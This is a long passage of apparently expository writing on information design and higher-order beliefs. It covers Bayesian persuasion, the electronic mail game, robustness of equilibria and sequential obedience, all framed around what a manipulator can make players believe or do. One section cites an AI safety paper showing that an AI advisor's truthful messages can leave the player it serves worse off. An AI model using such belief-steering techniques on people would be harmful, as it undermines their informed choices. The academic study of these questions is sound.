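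As c falls, the manipulator has to make the official investigation more accurate to compensate. When c reaches 4/7 (about 57%), the investigation must be perfectly accurate. Below that, the judge acquits everyone, because an incriminating result leaves the probability of guilt under 0.5 whatever the manipulator does. If cheap forgery makes substitution more likely, a manipulator who relies on a trusted institution can therefore suddenly lose all his influence.

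The cap holds only if the listener also knows that someone is designing her signals. In Liu and Zhu's *Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (2025), she believes her observations come from an undisturbed process, while a hidden manipulator chooses how they relate to the facts she cannot observe. A judge who wrongly believed that investigations were always accurate would convict all 100 defendants if the prosecutor made every result point to guilt.

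### When priors differ

Bayes plausibility implies that a manipulator cannot expect to move a listener's belief in a particular direction, but only if they share a prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study people who openly disagree about how likely each state is but agree about how likely each test result would be in each state.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects.

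| Benefit | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. She expects that revealing the exact benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run a pilot test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects the test to produce an average effort of 1.8. He puts that probability at only 0.6, so he expects the average to stay at 1.7. If they shared a prior, no test could raise the average effort she expects.

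Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement changes how often the manipulator expects each test result, but doesn't give him new ways to persuade. Once both priors are known, either person's belief after a test determines the other's, whatever the test was. The manipulator gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors when the listener's action equals her expected value of some quantity with at least three possible values, and his payoff varies smoothly with that action and always depends on it. But in one of their two-state examples, he never gains by providing evidence, because his interests are so opposed to the listener's that any evidence moves her action the wrong way for him.

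The cap on the prosecutor changes too. Suppose the judge still believes 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows the true figure is 50%. The same investigation now leads the judge to convict all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, or 71% of defendants. So a manipulator can exceed the limit set by the listener's prior if that prior is wrong in his favor. This matters most for new questions, since Alonso and Câmara give a lack of experiments or historical records as one reason people's priors differ.

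They assume that people agree about what the evidence means. A manipulator who can also supply an interpretation of it has more room.

### Who chooses the equilibrium

An information structure can leave a game with several equilibria, and under the theory described so far, the manipulator can pick the one he likes best. In the Red–Blue game, someone who earns a commission on Blue would then not need to give the players any information, because Blue–Blue is already an equilibrium and he could select it. Being able to pick the equilibrium helps him less if he wants Ann and Bob to choose different colours. Obedience requires that a player told to choose Red be at least 80% sure the other will choose Red, and that a player told to choose Blue be at most 80% sure of this. Ann and Bob can therefore end up with different colours at most 32% of the time.

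*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) gives an example in which a well-meaning manipulator could raise everyone's average payoff. Each person in a large population can join a platform or stay out, and staying out always pays 1. If a share y of the population joins, joining pays 4y when y is at most one half and 4 − 4y when y is larger, because the platform becomes congested. Without outside information, the average payoff is 1 in every equilibrium.

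Suppose a mediator tells everyone to stay out one time in three, and otherwise tells a randomly chosen half to join. People who are told to join earn 2. Those who are told to stay out think the platform is equally likely to be empty or half full, so joining would pay them 0 or 2. That averages 1, no more than staying out does, so they have no reason to disobey. The average payoff rises to 1.33. Nothing about the platform was uncertain, so the recommendations work only by informing people about each other's choices.

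But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the mediator and stays out. Koessler and colleagues identify a class of games without this problem, including choices between roads that become less attractive as more people use them. In these games every information structure leads to a single equilibrium outcome, so a manipulator can be confident of getting the outcome he designed for, or one as close to it as he likes. In coordination games he generally has no such guarantee, and players may even settle on the equilibrium that is worst for him. Bergemann and Morris also assume there is only one manipulator.

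### When accurate information does harm

On average, more information cannot hurt a rational person deciding alone, but it can hurt a player in a game, because other players respond to what she knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which an AI system knows the state and chooses its messages to benefit one player, but leaves that player worse off.

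That player is the "defender" and her opponent is the "attacker". The state is A or B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Defender guesses correctly | Defender declines | Defender guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses L | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
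| Attacker chooses R | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose the AI can privately tell her the state. A correct guess beats declining whatever the attacker does, so the AI always tells her and she always guesses. The attacker knows about the AI and expects this, so he switches to L, and she gets 2. If he had not known about the AI, he would have stayed with R and she would have got 4, so her loss comes from his correct belief about what she knows.

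In the other example, the AI can speak only in public, but the attacker can verify what it discloses. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Attacker launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Attacker does not attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker does not know whether the defender is strong or weak, a minor attack is best for him on average, and she gets 2 either way. When she is strong, the AI can raise her payoff to 3 by disclosing her strength, which deters him completely. But the attacker then correctly infers from silence that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

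In both cases, the defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to giving no information. It cannot, because once it knows the state, giving information is sometimes in the defender's interest. These examples prove that such losses are possible, but not that they are common, and both depend on the attacker knowing that the AI is there. Neither game is zero-sum, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

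Mattsson and colleagues give an example of a game with directly opposed interests in which selective public advice helps the defender. There are four equally likely states. If both players know the state, the defender is sure to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the state, the defender's average payoff is 0.5, the same as with no advice. If the AI announces only the states that favour the defender, the attacker can infer from its silence that one of the other two has occurred, but not which one. He can't take advantage of the state without knowing which it is, so the defender's average payoff rises to 0.75.

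## The view that small errors about others' beliefs can undo an equilibrium

The judge, the bureaucrat and the firms in the earlier examples all know how their signals are generated, and this is common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players come very close to common knowledge of the payoffs but still cannot reach an equilibrium that both prefer. Nobody lies to them, and both are right about the payoffs. A manipulator may therefore be able to undo an equilibrium through a small gap in common knowledge, without changing what anyone believes about the game itself.

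### The electronic mail game

Ann and Bob command two armies facing a common enemy, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each must attack or hold without seeing what the other does. Holding always has a payoff of 0, and attacking a strong enemy has a payoff of −2. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Bob attacks | Bob holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann attacks | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
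| Ann holds | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, both generals attacking would be a Nash equilibrium, and so would both holding. But only Ann learns the enemy's strength. If the enemy is weak, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has probability ε of being lost. The generals cannot influence the exchange, and each sees only how many messages their own computer sent.

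In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) works through the game with ε = 1/10, so the computers send ten messages on average when the enemy is weak. The argument starts from the shortest exchanges.

- Ann's computer has sent nothing. She knows that the enemy is strong, so she holds.
- Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either the enemy is strong, or it is weak and Ann's first message went astray. The first is ten times as likely, so it has probability 10/11. Even if Bob were sure that Ann attacks a weak enemy, attacking would give him 10/11 × (−2) + 1/11 × 1, or about −1.73. He holds.
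- Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went astray, with probability 10/19, or Bob's reply did, with probability 9/19. If her message went astray, Bob has sent nothing and will hold. Attacking would therefore give her at most 10/19 × (−2) + 9/19 × 1, or about −0.58. She holds.
- Bob's computer has sent one message and heard nothing more. He faces the same odds that Ann is one step behind him, and he has just worked out that she would then hold. He holds too.

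The last step repeats for two messages, three, and every higher number, so holding is the only rationalizable action no matter how many confirmations arrive.

Making the channel more reliable doesn't help. When a general gets no reply to his latest message, the message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the reply could be lost only if the message had arrived. Each general therefore thinks it more likely than not that the other didn't receive his latest message. Even if only one message in a million were lost, so that the computers sent a million on average, the generals would still hold back.

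The payoffs matter more, because with a reliable channel the argument works only where holding is the risk-dominant action. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in *Rubinstein's Proof*, runs the same induction with a gain of 2 from a joint attack and a loss of 4 from a lone one. But if a lone attack on a weak enemy meant a loss of only 0.5 in the game above, Ann could rationally attack after a single message.

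The generals lack common knowledge that the enemy is weak. Suppose Ann's computer has sent two messages and Bob's has sent one. Both know that the enemy is weak, and each knows that the other knows. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows that he knows, since his confirmation may not have reached her. Each further message adds one order of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

### The same knowledge, the opposite choice

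Distant doubts can also lead the generals to attack. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, compare two versions of the game. In both, a joint attack on a weak enemy has a payoff of 0.4, a lone attack has a payoff of −0.6, and half of all messages are lost. In the first version, the enemy might instead be strong, and everyone holds, as before. In the second, the enemy might instead be so feeble that attacking has a positive payoff whatever the other general does, and Ann's computer sends its first message only if the enemy is merely weak.

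In the second version, Ann attacks if she sees a feeble enemy. If Bob has heard nothing, he thinks she has probably seen one, so he attacks. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob has heard nothing. Attacking then gives her at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07, so she attacks a merely weak enemy too. The same induction then ends with everyone attacking.

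In both versions, a general whose computer has sent or received fifty messages knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other general knows this, and so on through fifty orders. Yet the general must hold in one version and attack in the other, because of a possibility that both generals have long since ruled out. By the same arithmetic, the general must attack in the second version only if more than a third of messages are lost, while in the first the general must hold at any rate of loss.

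### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz show that almost any game with several rationalizable actions behaves this way. A player's first-order belief is about the state of the world, which here includes everyone's payoffs. Her second-order belief is about the state and the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. The theorem requires a richness condition, under which each action of each player is strictly best in some possible state, whatever the others do. It also assumes that the initial model has finitely many states and finitely many possible beliefs for the players.

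If an action is rationalizable for a player, then for any number k and any margin, however small, there are alternative beliefs that make it her only rationalizable action and differ from her actual beliefs by less than the margin at each of the first k orders. The change is small only in this sense, because her beliefs of order k + 1 and above may change completely. The action then remains her only rationalizable one under any further change that is small enough in the same sense.

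The Red–Blue game shows how the proof works. Ann knows the true payoffs and knows that Bob knows them. But suppose she believes Bob thinks she has been misled into expecting 1200 from Blue whatever he does. If Bob did think this, he would expect her to choose Blue and would choose it himself, so Ann must choose Blue. Her first two orders of belief are correct and only the third is wrong. We can correct the third as well by moving the mistake to the fourth, so that Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes that he expects 1200 from Blue. She still has to choose Blue, and we can move the mistake up as many more orders as we like.

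The same construction can make Red the only rationalizable choice for both players. It can also make Red the only one for Ann and Blue the only one for Bob, though no equilibrium in definite choices has them choosing different colours. Theorists often narrow down a game's equilibria with refinements, which are extra criteria that some equilibria fail. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that no refinement yields a robust prediction beyond those rationalizability already gives, and in the Red–Blue game rationalizability gives none. Where each player has only one rationalizable action, as in the prisoner's dilemma, small changes in belief don't change what the players choose.

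### What a manipulator would have to control

Weinstein and Yildiz consider a researcher who can observe players' beliefs only up to some order, so their theorem is about what the researcher can predict. Its implications for someone who wants to change those beliefs are less clear.

The manipulator in the Red–Blue example needs to reach only Ann, with a message such as "Bob knows the real payoffs, but he thinks you've been told that Blue pays 1200." Showing her the real payoffs wouldn't counter this, since she already knows them, and neither would showing her that Bob knows them. Even if the organizers established the facts through ten orders, a doubt at the eleventh could have the same effect. Announcing the payoffs to both players in the same room would rule out doubts at every order, because it would make the payoffs common knowledge.

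But a manipulator has little reason to target high-order beliefs. Once Ann is certain of the third-order falsehood, nothing she believes at the fourth order or above can change her choice, because the first three rounds of elimination have already settled it. The easiest target is therefore the lowest order that nobody has secured. Higher-order beliefs are also harder for the victim to form. Weinstein and Yildiz themselves suggest that players have their beliefs "only partially articulated in their own minds", and a message with ten nested clauses would probably leave Ann with no definite belief. Direct lies about beliefs therefore seem plausible at the second or third order but far-fetched at the tenth.

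The electronic mail game suggests that a manipulator can create higher-order doubts without spelling them out, by making a private channel unreliable and letting both players know it. The players then derive the doubts themselves. This works only if they start with a serious first-order doubt, such as the even chance that the enemy is strong, and are willing to work through the induction.

The beliefs needed to undo an equilibrium may hardly ever arise in practice, and Weinstein and Yildiz give an example that supports this. An observer initially gives some probability to the payoffs being common knowledge, and some to each version of their mail game. If the observer then finds that the players' beliefs are correct through a very high order, common knowledge becomes by far the most likely explanation. This is a good reason not to worry about such beliefs arising by accident, but it offers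 less protection against a manipulator, who can choose them deliberately.

In some games, high-order beliefs hardly matter. *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz 2007) gives a condition under which the effect of all beliefs above order k shrinks exponentially as k grows. Suppose two firms each set a price halfway between their estimate of demand and their estimate of the other's price. First-order beliefs then have a weight of 1/2, second-order beliefs 1/4, and so on. All beliefs above the tenth order together account for about a thousandth of the price, so a manipulator would have far more effect by lying about demand. Ann's choice between Red and Blue is more vulnerable to changes in high-order beliefs because it flips at a threshold, and each flip can cause another.

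### Repeated games

*Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2013) extends the result to games that repeat without end, even though players in these games can watch what others do. Under the standard "folk theorem", sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium almost any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold them down to. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that each of these payoff combinations is also the only rationalizable outcome, to within any chosen margin, under some beliefs arbitrarily close to the original ones. Players with those beliefs also expect roughly those payoffs.

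This holds even if the players have common knowledge that they are repeating the same game and of how much they value the future, and can doubt only that game's payoffs. For example, when a prisoner's dilemma is played twice and the payoffs are common knowledge, the only equilibrium outcome is that both players defect in both rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz start with a player, Bob, who is nearly certain that he is in a prisoner's dilemma and that Ann will defect throughout. He allows a small chance that cooperating is best for both of them, in which case she will cooperate. He defects in the first round. If Ann surprises him by cooperating, he concludes that cooperating is best for both of them and cooperates in the second round.

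Suppose Ann thinks Bob probably reasons this way. If she cooperates in the first round, he will cooperate in the second, and she prefers being exploited once and exploiting him once to two rounds of mutual defection. So she cooperates. She has the same slight doubt about the payoffs as he does, so in the second round she copies what he did in the first. If both players have Ann's beliefs, they cooperate in both rounds, although each expected the other to defect in the first.

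Watching the other player does not protect against this, because a surprising move changes what the observer believes about their own payoffs. After planting the initial doubt, a manipulator could rely on the players' own moves to undo the equilibrium.

### What players are able to doubt

The richness condition is demanding. Penta (2013) points out in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that in an auction it requires, for every bid, a possible state in which that bid is best whatever the others bid, even if the rules make the bid plainly foolish. Players would in effect have to doubt whether bidders know the rules, or whether they prefer to pay less. A manipulator who cannot make players entertain such doubts may not be able to use the theorem.

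Penta replaces richness with a set of actions built in steps. The set starts with the actions that are dominant in some state the players consider possible. Each step adds any action that is the only best response to some belief about the state and the others' choices from the set, until there are none left to add. A small change in beliefs can make a rationalizable action in the final set the only rationalizable one, provided the action is a best response to a belief that the others will also choose from the set. An *Erratum* tightens this condition by requiring the others' actions to pass the same test.

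Ordinary doubts can be enough. In Penta's example, two people each propose 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 as the quantity of a public good, and the average is provided. Both want the average to be as close as possible to an ideal level, which could be any of the same five values. The only dominant proposals are 0 when the ideal is 0 and 1 when the ideal is 1. But someone who thinks the ideal is ¼ and expects the other to propose 0 should propose ½. Someone who thinks the ideal is ½, and expects the other to propose 0 with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼, should propose ¾. All five proposals enter the set, and the negative result returns in full even though nobody doubts the rules. Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, also do without the richness assumption in games where players choose from a continuous range and each player's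 payoff is strictly concave in their own choice.

The 2007 theorem also assumes that players have no private information about payoffs. In *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, Penta (2012) calls this assumption unnatural in many settings. He works out which predictions are robust without it, including in dynamic games, where players move in sequence. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) drops the richness assumption in dynamic games too, and gives an example in which the result depends on which doubts players can have.

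Ann can stay out, in which case she and Bob each get 2, or enter. If she enters, they each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. If their choices match, each gets 3. If not, Bob gets 0 and Ann gets ω for choosing left or −ω for choosing right. Ann knows ω. Both players start out sure that ω is 0 and that the other is sure of this too. The cases in the table differ in which other values of ω are conceivable.

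| Conceivable values of ω | What small changes in belief can single out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since there is nothing to doubt |
| 0 and 4 | Only Ann entering and choosing left, and Bob choosing left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | Any rationalizable action of either player |

If ω were 4, Ann's best plan would be to enter and choose left, whatever Bob did. If Bob believed that ω was 4, he would choose left too, and if Ann thought he believed it, she would enter and choose left even though she knew that ω was 0. Doubts about whether ω is 4, or whether the other player believes it is, can steer the players only toward left, so a manipulator who wants them to choose right must first make it conceivable that ω is −4.

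Wang also considers doubts about whether one player will see the other's move before choosing. If players can have only these doubts, the robust prediction for each player is the action they would choose if they moved first and the other player saw it, along with their best response to the action the other player would choose in that position. In the Red–Blue game, both players would choose Red when moving first, because whoever sees Red will choose Red. Small doubts about visibility can therefore favour the better equilibrium, while small doubts about payoffs can favour either.

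### Doubts about how others reason

All these results assume that players can carry an induction through any number of steps and that everyone is certain everyone else can. Many readers share Rubinstein's view that real generals would attack after enough messages, and experimental subjects do so at first.

Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, explains this with players who can reason only a limited number of steps and who each think the other reasons fewer steps than they do. Level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 Bob who has heard nothing holds, because the enemy is probably strong, but he attacks after one message. With ε at 1/10 and the original payoffs, a level-2 Ann who has sent one message and received no reply assigns probability 10/19 to Bob having heard nothing. In that case a level-1 Bob would hold and a level-0 Bob would attack. Attacking is worthwhile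 for her if the probability that Bob attacks is at least 2/3. She therefore attacks if she thinks there is at least a 37% chance that he is at level 0, and her attack stops the induction almost at its start.

Whether generals can coordinate an attack depends on how much weight they put on others who reason almost as far as they do. If that weight stays low enough, some finite number of messages leads generals at every level to attack. This remains true if some players reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their share. But if every player is sure that the other is exactly one level below, higher levels can need ever more messages, so no number is enough for all of them. Strzalecki also finds that if level-0 generals never attack, regardless of the messages they receive, everyone else can refrain from attacking too. A manipulator facing such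 players could ignore their higher-order beliefs and try to change what they expect the least thoughtful players to do.

Lederman keeps the players' ability to reason unlimited and drops only the assumption that they are commonly certain of each other's rationality. In his model, Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is reckless and will attack after sending a single message, whereas a rational Ann would attack only after sending a second. If Bob has received one message and replied, he puts the probability that she will attack at 15/19. His expected payoff from attacking is then 7/19, so he attacks even if he is perfectly rational. In one case in the model, both generals are rational and each is certain that the other is, yet both attack after sending two messages because they are not certain of each other's certainty. Lederman shows that the doubt can occur at any finite order of belief.

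He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a convenience that makes models easier to solve, and that people can be rational without it. Dropping this assumption can also restore some of the predictions lost under the structure theorem. Wang reports that Heifetz and Kets (2018) and Germano and colleagues (2020) allowed for doubts about others' reasoning or rationality, and found that robust predictions could again be sharper than their weaker version of rationalizability.

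A manipulator can therefore target a player's reputation. If Bob comes to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ann is timid and will hold no matter what she hears, he will hold too, even if they both have proof that the enemy is weak.

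## The view that some equilibria withstand small errors

The mail game and the structure theorem both rely on an order of belief that nobody has secured, and nobody can secure every order one by one. But players may not need full common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

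The list of conditions is still infinite, but one test covers them all. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. Suppose the organizers of the Red–Blue game announce the payoffs over a loudspeaker, and Ann and Bob each have a 95% chance of hearing them, independently of each other. When both have heard, each is 95% sure that the other has too, so "both heard" is a 0.95-evident event and the payoffs are common 0.95-belief. The generals in the mail game never reach even common ½-belief that the enemy is weak, however many confirmations they exchange, because each thinks it more likely than not that his latest message was lost.

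To see why this is enough for an equilibrium, we need to measure how much confidence the equilibrium requires. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever she believes with probability at least p that the others will play their part. Red–Red is 0.8-dominant and Blue–Blue is 0.2-dominant. Now suppose Ann and Bob each plan to choose Red whenever the payoffs are common 0.8-belief. Whenever this condition holds, each is at least 80% sure that it holds, and so at least 80% sure that the other will choose Red, which makes Red a best response. The induction that ruled out the generals' attack therefore cannot start.

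An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by switching alone. Every strict equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1, so it survives when the payoffs are common p-belief with p close enough to 1. How close depends on the game. If Ann and Bob caught the announcement only 75% of the time, this argument would still apply to Blue–Blue but not to Red–Red.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that a similar-sounding condition gives no such protection. Under this condition, Ann is 99% sure of a fact, 99% sure that Bob is 99% sure of it, 99% sure that he is 99% sure that she is, and so on, and the same holds for Bob. Each statement concerns one person's belief at a time, whereas common p-belief requires each player to be confident that both believe the fact at once. Morris constructs cases in which all these statements almost always hold, yet the fact is never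 common belief, even at the 51% level.

### The Kajii–Morris test

Outsiders can rarely check whether players have common p-belief, but they can more easily say that the payoffs are almost certainly what they seem. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria survive under this weaker assumption. They call a game of incomplete information "nearby" if it has the same players and actions and if, with probability 1 − ε, everyone has the original payoffs and knows their own. In the remaining cases, the payoffs can be anything, and players can have any information about which case they are in. An equilibrium is robust if, once ε is small enough, every nearby game has an equilibrium with almost the same pattern of actions.

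An example adapted from Kajii and Morris's *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (2019) shows that Red–Red fails this test. Suppose Ann's and Bob's computers exchange automatic confirmations, one message in ten gets lost, and both players know that a manipulator will pay Ann to choose Blue if she receives exactly fifty. She receives exactly fifty about six times in a million. But if Bob has received 49 or 50 messages, he thinks there is roughly an even chance that Ann has received fifty. He needs only a little more than a 20% chance of Blue to choose Blue himself, so he does. Ann then chooses Blue if she has received 49 or 51. The same reasoning extends to lower and higher counts, until neither player ever chooses Red.

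Blue–Blue passes. Suppose the manipulator instead pays Ann to choose Red in some rare case. For Red to spread one step further, the player at that step must think it at least four times as likely that the other has already switched as that they haven't. If the players share a prior, each new step must then be at most a quarter as likely as the one before. A disturbance that starts with probability ε therefore reaches at most

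ε × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4ε/3

of all cases. An earlier version of the 1997 paper (1995) proves that no other arrangement of information can do more damage. In general, suppose each player i's action is best whenever she gives a probability of at least pᵢ to the others playing theirs. If these levels add up to less than 1, every nearby game has an equilibrium in which the players keep to the original one with a probability of at least

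1 − ε × (1 − min pᵢ) / (1 − Σ pᵢ).

If the levels add up to 1 or more, a disturbance can spread to everyone however rare its source.

Cheaper manipulation would correspond to a higher ε here. If manipulators reach players in 1% of cases, Ann and Bob can still play Blue–Blue at least 98.7% of the time. At 30% the guarantee drops to 60%, and at 75% there is none. Even a strong guarantee isn't clearly good for the players, since Blue–Blue gives them both a lower payoff than the equilibrium that a six-in-a-million bribe can undo.

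### Which equilibria pass

In almost every game with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium is robust. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, the robust one is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game this follows from the formula, because two equal levels sum to less than 1 only if each is below one half.

The condition is much harder to meet in larger groups. With ten players, the levels must average less than 0.1, so a typical player must be willing to play her part even if she is 90% sure that somebody else won't. For symmetric two-action coordination games, however, Kajii and Morris report a more useful rule in their survey. The robust equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks every possible number of others choosing it is equally likely. Suppose Ann and nine other players each choose between Blue, which always pays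 800, and Red, which pays 1000 if enough of the others choose it and nothing otherwise. If one other is enough, Red pays 900 on average under that belief, so everyone choosing Red is robust. If three others are required, Red pays 700 on average, so everyone choosing Blue is robust.

For games whose players differ, theorists use a potential, a single function of everyone's actions that changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. If the potential of Blue–Blue in the Red–Blue game is set at 0, the potential of Red–Red is −600, because Ann would lose 800 by switching to Red alone and Bob would then gain 200 by joining her. Blue–Blue has the highest potential, so it is robust, as any equilibrium that uniquely maximizes the potential must be. In two-action coordination games, a version of this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

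Some games have no robust equilibrium, even when their only equilibrium is strict. In an example from the 1995 version, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe action that gives a payoff of ¼. The players form a circle, and each has the next player as an adversary. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if her adversary chooses the opposite face, −1 if he chooses the same face, and 0 if he plays safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to play safe, but a player who is more than 5/8 sure that her adversary will choose heads does better with tails. Suppose there is a tiny chance that one player is bound to choose heads. The player whose adversary he is chooses tails when she thinks this likely enough, the player whose adversary she is then chooses heads, and the reaction continues round the circle so that nobody with ordinary payoffs ever plays safe. As the initial chance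 shrinks towards zero, the players' average payoff approaches 1/3, which is more than the ¼ they each get in the equilibrium.

Robustness also concerns only the average pattern of play. In Ann and Bob's coin-matching game, the equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time is robust. Kajii and Morris describe a nearby game in which each player's information fully determines their choice. Heads and tails still come up equally often overall, but anyone who knew what the players had observed could predict every move.

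### Which errors count as small

Weinstein and Yildiz find that refinements add nothing robust to rationalizability, while Kajii and Morris find a robust equilibrium in nearly every two-by-two game. The two results allow different errors. Weinstein and Yildiz start with a player's beliefs and change the higher-order ones at will, without asking how often anyone would come to hold the new beliefs. In the version of their mail game where the generals attack, there was a substantial chance from the start that the enemy was weak. Kajii and Morris require unusual cases to be unlikely from the start, and judge an equilibrium by average play across all cases.

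| Errors allowed | What is sure to survive |
|---|---|
| Any change in a player's beliefs above some order | Only what rationalizability already predicts |
| Any rare departure from the original payoffs, if players share a prior | Equilibria with confidence levels that add up to less than 1, and unique potential maximizers |
| Rare departures that leave the payoffs common p-belief, with p near 1, almost all the time | Every strict equilibrium |
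| Rare departures where one player's information reveals almost nothing about another's | Every strict equilibrium |

The last row implies that a manipulator who misleads people at random, with no pattern for others to reason about, does little damage to a strict equilibrium beyond the people he misleads. He can undo the equilibrium with little effort only if Ann's information is connected to Bob's.

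The second row depends heavily on the common prior, as Kajii and Morris show. Suppose there are 200 possible situations in a row, and the payoffs are wrong only in the first two. Ann cannot tell the first from the second, the third from the fourth, and so on, while Bob cannot tell the second from the third, the fourth from the fifth, and so on. Ann thinks odd-numbered situations are far more likely than even-numbered ones, and Bob thinks the reverse. Each is 99% sure in advance that the payoffs are right. But wherever they are in the row, each is nearly certain that they are in the lower-numbered of the two situations he or she cannot tell apart. If Ann is bound to choose Red in the first two situations, Bob will choose Red in the third, so Ann will choose it in the fourth, and so on to the end of the row. Blue–Blue is then never played, whereas under a common prior its probability could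 fall by no more than 4ε/3.

A manipulator could easily create such disagreements by telling different people different stories. The Kajii–Morris guarantee therefore protects better against stray errors than against a campaign that targets each player separately. Monderer and Samet's result needs no common prior, so a public announcement can still sustain an equilibrium if players can be confident that others have heard it.

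### Players who are already uncertain

The original test starts from a game with known payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends it to games whose players are already uncertain about the payoffs. In one example, two players each choose one of two actions without knowing which of two equally likely states they are in. Both get 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is ½ whatever they do, so every combination of actions is an equilibrium.

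Morris and Ui then add a rare third state, in which one player has a dominant action, and give the players linked signals like those in the mail game. In the new game's only equilibrium, the players match whenever they should match and differ whenever they should differ, so each gets 1 in both main states. Yet each player's own signal leaves those two states about equally likely. The signals are useful only in combination, so someone who examined one player's messages would learn almost nothing about which of the two states had occurred.

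No Nash equilibrium of the original game resembles this outcome, so none is robust. Morris and Ui therefore look for robust outcomes among the Bayes correlated equilibria in which no player's recommendation changes her beliefs about the state or about what the others know. They prove that the set of these equilibria with the highest expected potential is robust. In coordination games that have a potential, a unique potential-maximizing equilibrium is robust on its own, as before.

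### What a manipulator can guarantee

A manipulator can also use a rare case that spreads through players' reasoning to bring about an equilibrium he wants. Bergemann and Morris's method, described earlier, lets the manipulator pick his favourite equilibrium whenever his signals allow several. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, ask what he can achieve if players always settle on the equilibrium he likes least.

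Their main example has two firms that each decide whether to invest. Investing costs the first firm 7 and the second firm 8. A firm that invests gains 3 if the other does too, plus 9 if the state is good, which it is half the time. A firm that does not invest gets 0. The manipulator knows the state and wants as many firms as possible to invest.

| Payoff from investing | Alone, bad state | Together, bad state | Alone, good state | Together, good state |
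|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Second firm | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

If he can pick the equilibrium, he always tells the first firm to invest. He tells the second to invest whenever the state is good and four times in five when it is bad. When told to invest, the second firm puts the probability of the good state at 5/9 and expects the first firm to invest. Its expected payoff is therefore 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 5 = 0, which is just enough for it to invest. The first firm's expected payoff is 0.2. On average, 1.9 firms invest.

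But the same signals allow an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests. If the first firm expects the second not to invest, investing has an expected payoff of −2.5, and the second firm's prospects are even worse. A manipulator who cannot choose which equilibrium the firms play may get nothing.

To rule out the bad equilibrium, Morris and colleagues strengthen obedience, the requirement that each player do best by following her recommendation. Their stronger condition, sequential obedience, uses a thought experiment in which both firms start out not investing and the manipulator invites them to invest one at a time, in an order he draws at random. The firms know the probability of each order but not their own place in it. Each invited firm must strictly gain on average from accepting, even if it assumes that only firms invited earlier will accept.

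Suppose the manipulator invites both firms whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad. Suppose also that it invites the first firm before the other two-thirds of the time. The table shows how often each case arises.

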